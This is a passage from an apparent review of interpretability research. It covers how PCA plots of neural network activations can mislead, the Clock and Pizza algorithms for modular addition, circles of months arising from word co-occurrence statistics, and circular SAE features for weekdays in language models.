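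Such a network can be written down and checked by hand. Five units calculate max(0, x), max(0, x − 1), and so on up to max(0, x − 4), and the other five do the same with −x in place of x. Each group has output weights 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. For x = 3, the output is 3 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 9. The output equals x² for every whole number from −5 to 5, and between them it is never off by more than 0.25.

With these 11 whole numbers as inputs, the first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance. The activations' projection onto it rises steadily with x, from negative to positive. The component's entries for the second group of units are those for the first group with the sign reversed, while the output weights are the same for both groups. When the entries are multiplied by the output weights and summed, the two groups cancel, so the component is exactly perpendicular to the output weights and has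 no effect on the output.

The second component carries 25% of the variance and comes much closer. It lies at about 34 degrees to the output weights, and its values have a correlation of 0.99 with x². A researcher who already suspected that the network computed x² could find it there, but others would probably conclude from the plot that the layer mainly represents x.

Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge that looking at the output weights easily solves this case. They therefore describe a more realistic layer, with 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions in superposition. Each function uses ten neurons, which it shares with other functions. Every function has its own ten-dimensional region of the activation space, but these regions overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. A sparse autoencoder could return many directions that look related to some task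 on the examples that activate them most strongly, but that do not match the directions the next layer uses.

### Including what the next layer reads

*Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, by Shultz and Elman, describes an early remedy. In 1989, Sanger proposed studying the contributions of hidden units instead of their activations. A unit's contribution to an output is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to that output, with the sign adjusted so that positive contributions push the output towards the correct answer. A very active unit therefore contributes little if its connection is weak. Sanger applied PCA to the contributions in a small version of NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech.

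Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks whose connections skip layers, where hidden activations show only part of the computation. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane then applied a version without the sign adjustment to networks that had learned XOR for a grid of points. In one network, the first component accounted for 44.3% of the variance and separated the two answers. In an earlier analysis, which rescaled all contributions to the same variance and so removed the effect of the weights, the answers separated only on the third component.

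Contribution analysis corrects for connections of different strengths, but it doesn't solve the problem in the x² example, because it describes each connection's contribution and the output depends only on their sum. If each activation in that layer is multiplied by its output weight, the first component still accounts for about 68% of the variance, and the contributions along it still cancel when the output adds them up.

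Gradients do recover the right direction in this case. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the list of output weights for every input. In a larger network, the gradient usually changes with the input, and a researcher would need a way to combine gradients across many inputs and outputs. Chughtai and Bushnaq mention existing methods that use gradients or the activations of several layers at once, but they doubt that the standard versions can handle all their examples. For instance, if a layer only rotates the clock-face ring, a method trained on the activations before and after the rotation will find the ring in both. They prefer to decompose the weights directly.

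### The case for starting with activations

Several readers replied that interventions already solve much of the problem, since changing a pattern that exists only in the data should not affect what the network computes. For example, moving the activations off the ring on the clock face would not disrupt the network's addition.

Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that such tests provide some evidence but cannot distinguish a feature of the model from another direction close to it. The x² layer supports this, because moving the activations along the second component changes the output by 83% as much as moving them the same distance along the output weights. That component would therefore pass a simple intervention test despite being 34 degrees away from the output weights.

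Lampinen and colleagues raise a different problem with interventions. Researchers usually choose what to change by first looking at activations with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong change to one feature can also hide the effect of another, making the first look like the only one involved. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking which features account for each part of it. In their perceptron, this would quickly reveal that the easy feature cannot explain the network's correct answers about the hard one.

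Other readers thought the post's title too strong. They argued that a layer's activations are a natural place to start because they contain all the information that the rest of a simple layered network receives, and that a breakdown into concepts people understand is useful even if the network divides things up differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would apply to the raw list of neuron activations, which describes the layer perfectly but which hardly anyone finds sufficient. They saw working out how later layers use the activations as the main task, so if a method needs this information to find the right features, they took that as support for their point. They agreed that their examples were not conclusive and said this was why they put "may be" in the title.

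Another reader pointed out that weights are not enough either, because someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know what A and B are. That information comes from running real inputs through the network and seeing which activations they produce.

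## Modular addition: one circle and a dispute over the algorithm

Modular addition adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number n, and keeps the remainder. When n is 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers have analysed their weights and activations in more detail than those of almost any other network. The plots are unusually clean, yet researchers still disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned.

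Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign. The network looks up a learned list of 128 values, called an embedding, for each number. Attention, which moves information between tokens, then carries information about both numbers to the equals sign. There, a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the information, and a final set of weights gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

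The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Circles in the embeddings

In many such networks, the first two principal components of the embeddings show the numbers on a circle. The number a is at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 360° × k/n. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round it. With k = 1, they are in the usual clock order. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a network with n = 59 that had a circle with k = 17. Adding 1 moves a number 17/59 of a turn around that circle, so each number's nearest neighbours are the ones 7 higher and 7 lower.

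The circle can't come from the inputs. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, no closer to one number than to another, so training must have produced the arrangement. (In language models, by contrast, word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle.)

A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, and a plot can combine components from different circles. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. Others showed lines or looping curves, which the researchers did not explain. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the loops came from plotting components with different frequencies against each other. In one of their networks, components 1 and 2 both had frequency 35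 and formed a circle, as did components 3 and 4 at frequency 8. Plotting component 1 against component 3 from the same network gave a tangled loop.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues' measure checks each component separately, so mismatched pairs would pass it. Some of their components must have contained more than one frequency. PCA can also produce such components when two frequencies carry equal variance.

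### From the circles to an algorithm

The circles show where the network puts the numbers but not how it adds them. To find out, Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. A list of 113 values can contain 56 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine wave. The trained embeddings had large components at only six of these frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

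The weights from the hidden neurons to the logits depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

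These findings suggested that the network uses the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb),

and then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the five frequencies. The score is highest when c is correct. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, which leaves little margin for error. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

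Interventions by Nanda and colleagues supported this account. The trained network's loss, a measure of its error, was close to zero, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing. Keeping only the part of the hidden activations along the ten directions halved the loss, while removing that part raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the trained network's loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

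Knowing the frequencies also helped explain grokking. The network gradually built the wave-based solution between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this analysis as recovering the learned algorithm.

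*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. The identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b, and the ten directions lie after the point where this multiplication has to happen. Tests on those directions would therefore give similar results however the network gets from the circle to cos(w(a + b)).

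### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that differed in their attention. One used ordinary attention, which calculates an attention weight for each token from the tokens themselves and multiplies the token's information by that weight. It can therefore multiply something about a by something about b. In the other transformer, the researchers fixed the attention weights in advance, so it could only add the two embeddings before the hidden layer.

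Both networks had circular embeddings and added perfectly. Zhong and colleagues gave the name Clock to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and concluded that the network with ordinary attention used it. They argued that the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza. The table shows how each algorithm would add 2 and 4 modulo 12 on a circle with k = 1.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
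|---|---|---|
| Place 2 and 4 on the circle | 60° and 120° | 60° and 120° |
| Combine them | Add the angles: length 1 at 180° | Average the points: length 0.866 at 90° |
| Adjust the angle | Not needed | Double it: length 0.866 at 180° |
| Read the answer | 6 | 6 |

The two points are (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, 0.866). Using the identities above, the Clock computes a cosine of 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.866 × 0.866 = −1 and a sine of 0, which gives the point at 180°. The Pizza averages the points to get (0, 0.866), which lies inside the circle.

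In general, the average of the two points is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It points along half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double the angle. If the first factor is negative, the average points in the opposite direction, but doubling corrects this. For example, 0 and 10 sit at 0° and 300°. Half the sum of these angles is 150°, while the average of the two points lies at 330°. Both angles double to 300°, the position of 10.

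A network can double an angle without multiplication. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Two ReLU neurons can calculate an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For the average (0, 0.866), the difference |0| − |0.866| is −0.866, exactly the horizontal coordinate needed at 180°. A similar combination gives the vertical coordinate.

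### Opposite points

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza loses the information it needs to tell some sums apart when it averages the points. On the same circle, 1 and 7 sit directly opposite each other, at 30° and 210°, so their average is the centre, (0, 0). The average of 2 and 8 is also (0, 0), even though 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10.

When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. The fixed-attention network, with n = 59, had its main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and their average has length only 0.03. On the other two circles, the same pair's average has lengths 0.53 and 0.34. The network adds up the scores from all three circles, so it can get an answer from the two where the pair is not nearly opposite.

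To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with their projection onto a few principal components and ran the rest of the network as usual. With one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention had an accuracy that did not depend on a − b with one circle and was 100% with three.

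The fixed-attention network also had three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency turns a difference of 180° into 360°, so points that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the weaker one. Removing all three weaker circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles helped early in training and that the network later relied on them much less, although they remained visible in the embeddings.

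### Telling the two algorithms apart

Since the embedding plot looks the same for both algorithms, Zhong and colleagues devised two other measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. A network that adds the embeddings before doing anything else has identical gradients, so it scores 1. The fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the other 0.33.

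The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the length of the average. In the Pizza, the logit for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while in the Clock it is just cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer's logit should therefore depend on a − b only in the Pizza. To calculate the measure, the researchers group all pairs by a − b, find the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, average these and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that a − b largely determines the logit. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

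Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between the two extremes. With more weight on ordinary attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, though wider networks needed more weight to switch. One very wide network with fully ordinary attention still met their definition of a Pizza.

Logits that fit the Clock formula are weak evidence that a network uses the Clock. Yip and colleagues studied another network with fixed attention and expected its logits to match the Pizza formula, but that formula accounted for only 86% of the logits' variance, while the Clock formula accounted for 98%. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, and this extra signal strengthened the correct answer where opposite points weakened it. Zhong and colleagues removed these doubled frequencies when they isolated one circle, which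 helps explain why the Pizza formula fitted their isolated circles so well, at about 99%.

Yip and colleagues also worked out how the hidden layer doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly when the average points in a particular direction, and its output weights point to twice that direction. Adding up many such neurons approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

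taken over a full turn of the angle φ. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network they examined most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. This account explains the step from circle to answer that an embedding plot leaves out, and Yip and colleagues needed the weights of individual neurons to find it.

### One abstract algorithm

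McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which replaces a calculation modulo n with calculations modulo its coprime factors. Suppose n is 91, or 7 × 13, and the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 that meets both.

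Neurons can narrow down the answer in a similar way even when n is prime. With n = 59, a wave of frequency 15 peaks about every four numbers, so a neuron with this frequency raises the scores of answers spaced about four apart. Neurons with other frequencies raise the scores of answers with other spacings, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

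They tested the idea on thousands of transformers and perceptrons. In the first hidden layer, the weighted sum that a neuron receives before its ReLU, called its preactivation, was usually close to

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b),

where the phases φ_a and φ_b set which values of a and b the neuron prefers. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy, though transformers with several layers needed more complicated formulas after the first. They also calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, and found this pattern for n up to several thousand.

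Evidence for the comparison with the theorem itself is mixed. With n = 66, networks disproportionately learned frequencies that share a factor with n, which would let them use exact remainders. But 100,000 perceptrons trained with n = 91 showed no such bias.

This account does not show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong. McCracken and colleagues accept that a Clock and a Pizza can compute the same feature in very different ways, and compare them to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers.

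### The same disc in both networks

A second paper from the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), directly challenges the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. The researchers applied PCA to the first layer of hidden neurons, where the two should differ, starting with the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples.

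For each neuron, they recorded the preactivation for all 3,481 pairs of numbers (a, b) and used a Fourier transform to find its main frequency. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on each group separately, rather than on the whole layer, with one point for each pair.

In both networks, two components accounted for more than 99% of the group's variance, and the points filled the same disc. A perceptron that adds the embeddings directly also produced this disc. The Pizza algorithm should produce a disc because it places each pair of inputs at the average of two points on a circle, whereas the Clock algorithm would place every pair on the circle.

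A perceptron that receives the two embeddings concatenated (side by side) gave a different result. Its groups needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance, and the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that such networks behaved very differently but had left them for later study.

The phases explain both shapes. If every neuron in a group has equal phases for a and b, its preactivation is

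(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The group then carries only two numbers about each pair, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are the coordinates of the disc. If the two phases vary independently, the group carries cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, which trace out a torus. On the clock face with n = 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both map to (0, 0) on the disc. They map to different points on the torus, (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87), so later layers can still distinguish them.

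Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons usually had nearly equal phases with ordinary or fixed attention, but not with concatenated inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also defend the idea that networks trained on the same task find similar solutions, which the Clock and the Pizza had seemed to contradict. They argue that even the concatenated network belongs with the others, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

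In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own data, gradient symmetricity still separated many, but not all, of the networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends on a + b, as the Clock predicts. The researchers interpret this as attention doing a small amount of multiplication.

Opposite pairs lie near the centre of the disc, so a network that had only the disc should fail on them once it is left with one circle. The published Clock network did not fail on them, and its accuracy in the test by Zhong and colleagues was unrelated to a − b. The information that the disc lacks about these pairs may lie in the remaining variance of under 1%, much as low-variance directions carried the hard feature in the perceptron of Lampinen and colleagues. A researcher could check by removing the a + b term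 from the hidden neurons and repeating the one-circle test. If accuracy then collapsed for opposite pairs, the two networks would differ in a way that the disc plots do not show.

### Which neurons to project

PCA revealed different things depending on what researchers projected. The circles in the embeddings are consistent with either algorithm, but the disc and the torus in the hidden neurons are evidence about how each network combines its inputs. Inferring an algorithm from the circles of weekdays in language models requires the same caution.

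A projection of the whole hidden layer would have been much harder to read. If a network has three frequencies of equal strength, each with its own disc, the discs take up six dimensions, so the top two principal components carry only a third of the variance and may mix the frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues saw the disc only after sorting the neurons by frequency, which they could do because earlier work had shown that most neurons have one frequency.

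## Months arranged in a circle by word statistics alone

The networks that learned modular addition received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so their circles could only come from training on the task. Ordinary text, by contrast, already contains information about how words are related. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that counts of which words appear near each other are enough to place the months on a circle and historical years on a rippled curve. Plots of a language model's activations show similar shapes.

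Karkada and colleagues mainly used word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Such a model has no layers that process sentences and no task involving dates. They built theirs from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia by counting how often pairs of the 25,000 most common words appeared up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight.

### From word counts to a circle

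The circle follows from the counts in five steps.

1. Compare each pair of words with chance. If P_ij measures how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j how often each occurs at all, the entry for the pair is M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j). This is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.
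2. Turn the matrix M into embeddings. Models such as word2vec adjust the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors is close to M_ij. In 2025, Karkada and others had shown that the result is approximately the top eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.
3. Assume that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, counted the shorter way round the year. December and January then have the same entry as June and July. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.
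4. Find its eigenvectors. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and try the wave cos(30°kj), where k is a whole number. Multiplying it by the matrix gives Σ C(d) cos(30°k(j + d)), where C(d) is the entry for months d apart and the sum covers all 12 values of d. Since C(d) = C(−d), this equals cos(30°kj) × Σ C(d) cos(30°kd). The sum no longer depends on j, so the wave is an eigenvector and the sum is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sin(30°kj).
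5. Plot the months. Centring the data removes the constant wave, k = 0. The cosine and sine with the same k share an eigenvalue, so they come as a pair. If the pair with k = 1 has the largest eigenvalue, PCA places month j at a multiple of (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), which is a circle in calendar order.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the four seasons. Suppose M is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The row for spring is then (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and the other rows are shifted copies of it.

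| Wave | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine, one cycle | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sine, one cycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Cosine, two cycles | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Centring removes the constant wave, and the wave with eigenvalue 0 contributes nothing. The two remaining components have equal eigenvalues. After scaling, they place spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71), evenly spaced around a circle. PCA could return any rotation of these axes, but the seasons would still lie on the same circle.

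Real months only approximately satisfy the assumption in step 3. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart preserved 87% of the variance in the entries. The positions predicted from these averages matched the actual embeddings with a mean cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month names. Because "May" is usually a verb, the researchers counted it only when it appeared next to a number or another month. Without this filter, the mean cosine fell to 0.90.

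The symmetry guarantees waves, but the order around the circle depends on which wave has the largest eigenvalue. For months it is the slowest wave, because co-occurrence falls steadily with distance. Storan and colleagues found a different order for the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. How often two chords occur together depends mostly on the interval between them, and the strongest wave has k = 5. Neighbours on the resulting circle are five or seven semitones apart instead of one, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths.

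### Ripples as higher harmonics

The waves with larger k are higher harmonics. The wave with k = 2 completes two cycles a year, so if it peaks in January, it also peaks in July and is lowest in April and October. Plotting this wave as a third dimension above the circle bends the ring into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues call a "Calendar Pringle".

The ripples are smaller than the circle but still substantial. In the sample used by Storan and colleagues, the two components with k = 1 had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the two with k = 2 had 0.88 and 0.76. A component's size scales with the square root of its eigenvalue, so the loop with k = 2 is about two thirds as wide as the main circle, yet a plot of the top two components omits it.

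Unlike months, years form a sequence with two ends, so their co-occurrence matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues proved that the components are still waves if co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between two years. These waves need not complete a whole number of cycles, so the ends of the curve do not meet. The top two components trace an open loop, and faster waves add progressively smaller ripples. Character counts in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku also lie on a rippled curve. The embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles discuss those wars that co-occurrence for those years does not depend only on the distance between them.

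The ripples also help explain why linear probes can recover a year from a vector. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. The dates that a probe recovers from a language model may therefore be a by-product of word statistics.

The equivalents of these waves on a sphere are called spherical harmonics. An earlier study reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere matching their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that in five of seven models the sphere was only the lowest harmonic, with higher ones in later components. They also found a weaker version of the sphere in embeddings made from four astronomy books. These books are not fully independent evidence, because they chose them from 24 by testing whether objects close together in the sky also occurred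 close together in the text. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such relation.

### How closely a language model matches

Karkada and colleagues compared their word embeddings with the residual stream of the language model Gemma 2 2B, recorded on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a circle, and the years formed a rippled curve. The top components for 48 US states varied gradually across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on the distance between states.

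Some of the structure in the model's activations had sources other than word statistics. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 produced similar activations because they end in the same digits. For the states, the first component mainly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from one-token names, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

The mathematics covers only word embeddings. Both research groups acknowledge that extending it to a language model is an inference from the resemblance between the plots. The inference is reasonable, since a network trained to predict words has to learn which words occur together, but a similar plot does not prove that the circle arose in the same way.

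### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

To test whether the circle depends on the months appearing near each other, Karkada and colleagues set the entry of M for every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely reproduced the original values of the erased entries. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment edited the matrix, not the text. Deleting the sentences would have been a different test, because it would have pushed the entries towards −2 instead of setting them to 0.

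The explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues modelled this by giving each word i a peak time tᵢ and a probability at time t of

P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

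P_ij = P_iP_j(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. If the peaks are evenly spread, the matrix for all seasonal words is circulant, and its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. The months account for only 144 entries, so erasing them hardly changes the top eigenvectors when there are many other seasonal words.

The number of dimensions also matters. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words can keep only the strongest patterns in the matrix, and these fill in the erased entries. In the theory, an embedding with one dimension per word could reproduce the zeros instead.

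A smaller experiment supported this account. When Karkada and colleagues combined the 12 months with just 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the pairs of months erased, the months' embeddings still formed a circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months were in no clear order.

### Waves where nothing oscillates

The derivation applies to any data that change smoothly over time, not just language. Nearby moments resemble each other and distant ones do not, so the covariance between two moments depends largely on the time between them, and PCA returns waves. Shinn demonstrated this problem in 2023 and called it "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that smooth signals shifted in time produce oscillating components even if no signal oscillates.

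*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case from brain recordings. Suppose every neuron's activity rises and falls once, following the same bell-shaped curve z(t), but each neuron's timing differs by a small amount τ. Then

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t).

The data are mostly a mixture of two shapes, the bell and its slope z′(t), and the leading components resemble them. The slope is positive before the peak and negative after it, so it looks like one cycle of a wave, although no neuron behaved that way.

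A random walk produces even cleaner waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analysed a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Its position along component k closely followed cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n the total number of steps. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the first two components trace a parabola. Along the second component, the walk seems to travel out, turn round and come back. In the full space, it gets steadily farther from where it began, because with so many dimensions each step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

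The distance between the first and last items in the full space helps tell a true ring from a bent line. In the seasons example, winter and spring are as close as any other neighbouring seasons. Suppose instead that the items are four stages of a project, with a similarity of 0.5 between consecutive stages but 0 between the last and the first. PCA places these stages at about (0.69, 0.43), (0.43, −0.43), (−0.43, −0.43) and (−0.69, 0.43), which form an open U. In the full space, the first and last stages are 1.41 apart, while consecutive stages are 1 apart.

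Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that "January" occurs with "December" more often than with "August" in Wikipedia text, so the word statistics connect the end of the year to the beginning.

### False shapes and inherited ones

The random walk never turns, and only appears to if a reader mistakes a wave-shaped coordinate for an oscillation. PCA has not invented or moved any points, unlike t-SNE, which can draw clusters that do not exist in the data. If a network's activations produced such a plot, a researcher could conclude that they change smoothly along some sequence, and could often recover the order, but would have no reason from the plot to think that the network represents anything cyclic.

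The circle of months is real, because the vectors for December and January are close together in the full space, but it comes from the data. Prieto and colleagues showed this by making the same plot before and after training. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of Wikipedia text, and PCA on the 12 entries for the months already gave a circle. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learned to compress the 10,000 entries into 1,000 dimensions and reconstruct them. The directions it learned for the months also formed a circle.

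A circle of months that comes from word statistics shows that the network has retained the seasonal pattern in its training data and that later layers could use it. The circle alone does not show that the network calculates with dates, or that training produced the circle because it was useful for some task.

A shape inherited from the data also depends on the network. As Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, its directions for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, although the text had not changed, so the absence of a circle is not evidence that the training data lacked the pattern. When the autoencoder has few dimensions, related words share directions, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". With enough dimensions, it can represent each word separately. Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement at sizes where the months no longer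 formed a circle.

Some networks develop similar shapes without any such pattern in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one to state the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data and co-occurrence could not produce a map. The network formed one because answering required coordinates. A linear probe recovered the positions of cities left out of its training, accounting for 98% of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the activation directions that encoded position, and to 22.4% when they removed those directions instead.

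Word embeddings also arrange US states by location, though no navigation task explains the arrangement. A map that is a by-product of word statistics can therefore look like one that is part of a calculation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items occur together in the data. That check works for the cities but not for months in a language model, where both explanations may apply. The months are correlated in text, and the model may also need to work out which month comes five months after November. A model can use a circle that came from word statistics, so only an intervention can establish whether it does.

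Comparing a language model with word statistics can also show what the model adds. A word embedding has a single vector for "May" as both a month and a verb, which pulls it off the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the activations passed through the layers. Fixed word vectors don't change with context, so this correction must come from the model's processing of the surrounding words.

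## Weekdays in Llama: whether the model computes with the circle

To test whether a language model uses its circle of months to calculate, researchers ask it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and change its activations as it answers. They have done this with weekdays and months in several studies since 2024, and the later results contradict part of what the first seemed to show.

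### Circles in groups of SAE latents

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that need more than one direction. Each item in an SAE's dictionary, called a latent, has a single direction, so it can't cover a circle by itself. The researchers reasoned that an SAE would cover a circle with many latents, each pointing to a different part of it, and that neighbouring latents would have similar directions. They searched for such groups in three steps.

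1. Compare the directions of all the latents and group those with a high cosine similarity.
2. Run text through the SAE and rebuild each activation vector using only the latents in one group.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and look at the plots.

In GPT-2, this gave 1,000 groups, and the researchers inspected about half of them. Three contained circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found circles for the days and months, but no other clear examples. The circles usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the group was active.

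### Features that do not split into one-dimensional parts

Two unrelated features can also spread points across a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition of a feature that is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are the researchers' example.
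- The feature is a mixture, meaning that for some of the inputs b is zero and only a varies. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

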